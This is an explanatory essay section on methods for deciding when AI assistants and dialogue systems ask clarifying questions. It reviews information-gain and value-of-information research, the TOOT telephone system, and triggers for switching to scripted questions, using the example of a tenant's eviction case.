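Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, divided the work between GPT-4 and a statistical model. GPT-4 listed ten features that might affect which news articles a person likes, such as whether an article discusses science. The statistical model then created many imaginary readers, each of whom gives every feature a weight. An article's score is the sum of the weights of its features, and the probability that a reader prefers article A to article B is:

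1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

An imaginary reader who scores A one point higher than B would choose A 73% of the time. The program calculates the information gain of every comparison between two pairs of features. The gain is highest when the imaginary readers disagree but each has a clear favourite. GPT-4 turns the chosen comparison into an ordinary question with two made-up examples. When the person picks an example, the program gives more weight to the imaginary readers who would have picked it too.

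About 40 participants per method answered questions for five minutes and then picked one from each of 15 pairs of real newspaper articles. The full system predicted their choices better than the versions in which GPT-4 made up the questions, the predictions or both. Part of its advantage came from the statistical model, which predicted better than GPT-4 from the same answers. When GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open questions worked far better than the calculated comparisons. The statistical model couldn't use answers to the open questions because it accepts only a choice between A and B.

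People also ranked the ten features themselves, and their rankings predicted their choices poorly. This is a reason to ask people to compare examples rather than describe their priorities. But the system, like a paper form, can't discover a preference that isn't among GPT-4's ten features.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to ask questions on behalf of another AI agent that handles simulated customer requests at a shop or an airline. They knew each customer's true goal during training and rewarded a question by its information gain, which is how much the answer increased the probability the model gave to that goal. Not asking earned 0, and a distracting exchange could earn less than 0. The simulated customer revealed facts only in response to specific questions, so that the model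 couldn't earn rewards with vague ones.

Across five agents, the trained questioner raised the average success rate from 23.6% to about 27% while asking 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task, and the success rate fell slightly, to 23.0%. In another test, the success rate rose from about 15% to over 21% as the maximum number of questions increased, then levelled off or fell. The researchers think unnecessary exchanges distracted the agent.

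The gains look small partly because missing information was not the agents' main problem. One agent completed 15.4% of tasks with the vague requests and 17.8% with the trained questioner's help. It completed only 18% even when it received the customer's full request at the start, so better questions could hardly have helped it further.

### Choosing questions by their effect on the result

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models estimate the value of each question directly. The method follows five steps:

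1. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
2. It writes several closed questions.
3. For each question, it imagines the possible answers and estimates how likely they are.
4. It works out the best action after each answer, and from these the expected result.
5. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive one.

The tests used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one game, the model had to identify either an animal, worth 1 point, or a disease, worth 10, so it was worth asking more questions about the disease. With a penalty of 0.01 points per question, Dong and colleagues' method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best version of a simpler rule that asks until the model is confident enough. Across this game, flight recommendations and online shopping, their method matched or beat the best alternative in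 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty, even though the researchers had given the alternatives an advantage by tuning them by hand for each task.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also account for the possibility that the user will correct a wrong answer. Acting can then reveal what the user wants, as asking does, because Ruth may read a draft and reply that she wants to leave. In their method, REVOIR, a model writes several guesses about what the user wants, simulates how the user would answer a question or correct a draft if each guess were true, and compares the results.

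One test compared REVOIR with a version that maximizes information gain, using ambiguous factual questions and a small Llama model. With the largest allowance for reading and writing, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions and scored 0.553 for correctness, while the information-gain version asked 9.1 and scored 0.536. Answering immediately scored 0.495, and a model that had seen the correct answer scored 0.619 when it put the answer in its own words, so these small differences cover a fair part of the possible range. A cruder method, which generated 20 replies and decided by vote whether to ask or answer, scored 0.564 with as many questions as REVOIR but needed more computation.

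When the simulated user could correct answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer questions and corrections combined, while the other methods needed more combined. This supports stating an assumption and going ahead, at least when users notice mistakes and can easily fix them.

REVOIR's largest gain came in a simulated kitchen, where an assistant had to prepare meals for people with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of these preferences when it had examples of other people's preferences. A model trained for this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. An assistant that asked at every opportunity did about six points worse than REVOIR.

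Longer reasoning alone didn't produce the same behaviour. When GPT-5.4-mini reasoned for longer without REVOIR, it asked fewer questions, and its answers did not steadily improve. It apparently used the extra reasoning to work on the answer instead of checking whether it needed more information.

All these calculations depend on numbers that are hard to get. Dong and colleagues chose a fixed penalty for each question, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues penalized messages over a set number of words. Neither penalty was based on measurements of how much real people mind being asked. A rent office could start with rough figures from its own records, such as how many tenants give up at each extra question and how much a missed hearing usually costs them.

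A worse problem is that a model can assign value to a question only if its guesses include the possibility the question would test. If its guesses about Ruth don't include court papers, asking about them appears to have no value. FETCH's questions almost never covered domestic violence, and more careful arithmetic would not have helped if abuse was not among its guesses. A prepared list can supply the missing questions, which is the main reason for an assistant to leave free conversation at some point.

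### A telephone service that changed its questions

Researchers built systems that switch from free to scripted questions long before language models. Litman and Pan (2000), in *Predicting and Adapting to Poor Speech Recognition in a Spoken Dialogue System*, tested one called TOOT, which gave train times over the telephone. TOOT began with "How may I help you?" and let callers say as much as they liked. If it seemed to be mishearing them, it took more control in two stages:

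| Stage | Who leads | How TOOT checks what it heard |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The caller | Only before searching for trains |
| After signs of trouble | Both | It repeats what it heard and continues |
| After further trouble | TOOT, with one question at a time | It asks the caller to confirm each answer |

One caller wanted to travel from Baltimore to New York on Sunday at 8:30 in the evening. TOOT first misrecognized her request as a trip to Washington on Thursday, and later as a trip to Chicago on Tuesday. After the second switch, it asked for her destination, starting point, day and time separately, and recognized every answer correctly.

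The speech recognizer gave each utterance a confidence score. From 120 earlier calls, a learning program had derived a rule that a call was going badly if more than 3% of the caller's utterances had low scores. The rule classified almost 80% of those calls correctly. TOOT first applied it after four utterances, when one low score would be 25% of the total, so a single low score was enough to trigger a switch.

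Six students used this version for four tasks each, and six others used one that kept the open style throughout. Students got full credit for finding both the departure time and the length of the journey, and half credit for finding one of them. The average score was 0.65 with switching and 0.23 without. The difference was statistically significant, but the 24 calls in each group came from only six people, so the test probably makes it look more certain than it is. Calls were also shorter on average with switching, at 13.7 system turns compared with 17.4, though this could be due to chance.

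The experiment shows that switching is better than sticking with a style that isn't working, but not that TOOT should have begun with an open question. Litman and Pan mention in a footnote that, in earlier tests, a version that asked one question at a time from the start did as well as one that let callers change the style themselves. They suspect that experienced callers would have found the scripted version less suitable.

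Litman and Pan's *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* describes the version that callers controlled. That version beat a system with a fixed style, but callers first needed a short lesson in the commands, which someone who calls a rent office once is unlikely to want. Litman's project page, *Predicting and Adapting to Problematic Dialogues*, describes another option, passing a caller to a human operator when the software predicts trouble.

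### When to switch

A chatbot that reads typed text won't mishear "New York", but it can misunderstand a user in other ways. Several events could tell it to move to prepared questions:

| Event | Example | Prepared questions |
|---|---|---|
| A subject with known risks comes up | Ruth mentions rent arrears | Court papers, deadlines, safety at home |
| The next action is hard to undo | The assistant is about to email the landlord | What Ruth wants, what she can pay, whether to send it |
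| Required facts are still missing after several turns | Nobody has mentioned household size | Only the missing facts |
| The user corrects the assistant twice, or answers conflict | Ruth says she lives alone, then mentions her brother | Short questions that confirm one fact at a time |
| The user doesn't know what to say | Ruth types "I don't know where to start" | Easy factual questions first |

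TOOT tested a trigger similar to repeated misunderstanding, but none of the others, which are proposals based on the failures in earlier sections. The safest triggers are probably those that ordinary software can check, such as a missing field or an attempt to send an email, because they don't rely on the model to detect gaps in its own knowledge, which models do badly. Recognizing a risky subject does need a language model, since tenants may describe arrears in many ways, but classifying a message is easier than thinking of the right question.

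The trigger for a script can be sensitive if the script is short. Suppose three safety questions put 3 units of burden on each tenant in total, and 2% of tenants have a serious problem they would not otherwise mention. If missing that problem does 200 units of harm, asking everyone prevents 0.02 × 200 = 4 units of harm per tenant on average. This is more than the burden, so the questions are worth asking even though 98 of every 100 tenants gain nothing from them. A 40-question script would not be worth using unless it also prevented other mistakes.

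The chatbot should also tell the user what the script is for. In Microsoft's *Lesson 10 -- Mixed Initiative Forms*, a weather service that has twice failed to get an answer announces, "I'll ask you for information one piece at a time." A chatbot could tell Ruth that it has three quick questions about deadlines and will then go back to her letter. Without this warning, she may think it has ignored what she wrote.

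### How to return to conversation

TOOT could never go back to its open style, although callers who controlled the style themselves sometimes switched back. A service can allow a return to open questions by keeping the facts it needs separate from the way it asks for them. The web standards body W3C gives an example in VoiceXML 2.0, its language for telephone services. A weather service asks an open question about the city and state. If the caller says only "California", it records the state and asks for the city. If the caller stays silent twice, it asks for each item in turn. It then reads both back and, if the caller says they are wrong, clears them and returns to the open question.

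An AI assistant can use the same arrangement with a longer list. It should fill in whatever the user has already said, so that the script covers only the gaps. Clearing everything after one mistake is tolerable with two facts, but with twenty the assistant should instead correct the wrong one, check which other answers depended on it, and bring back any question it skipped because of the mistake. Direct File could do this, but OntoAgent had no step for reopening a topic.

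The assistant should leave the script when it has the required facts, or when further questions would burden the user more than they would help. It may also have to leave early. For example, if Ruth answers a question about court papers by saying that her brother has threatened her, the assistant should deal with the threat first and save the unanswered questions for later. It should not treat her reply as an invalid answer and repeat the question.

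Before continuing with the letter, the assistant can summarize what it has recorded and ask whether there is something else. Ruth may then say that the hearing is next week and that she isn't sure the flat is worth fighting for. The script has brought out the deadline, but none of its questions can settle what she should do about the flat. The assistant should then draft two short versions of the letter, one asking to stay and one offering a date to leave, and ask her what seems wrong with each.
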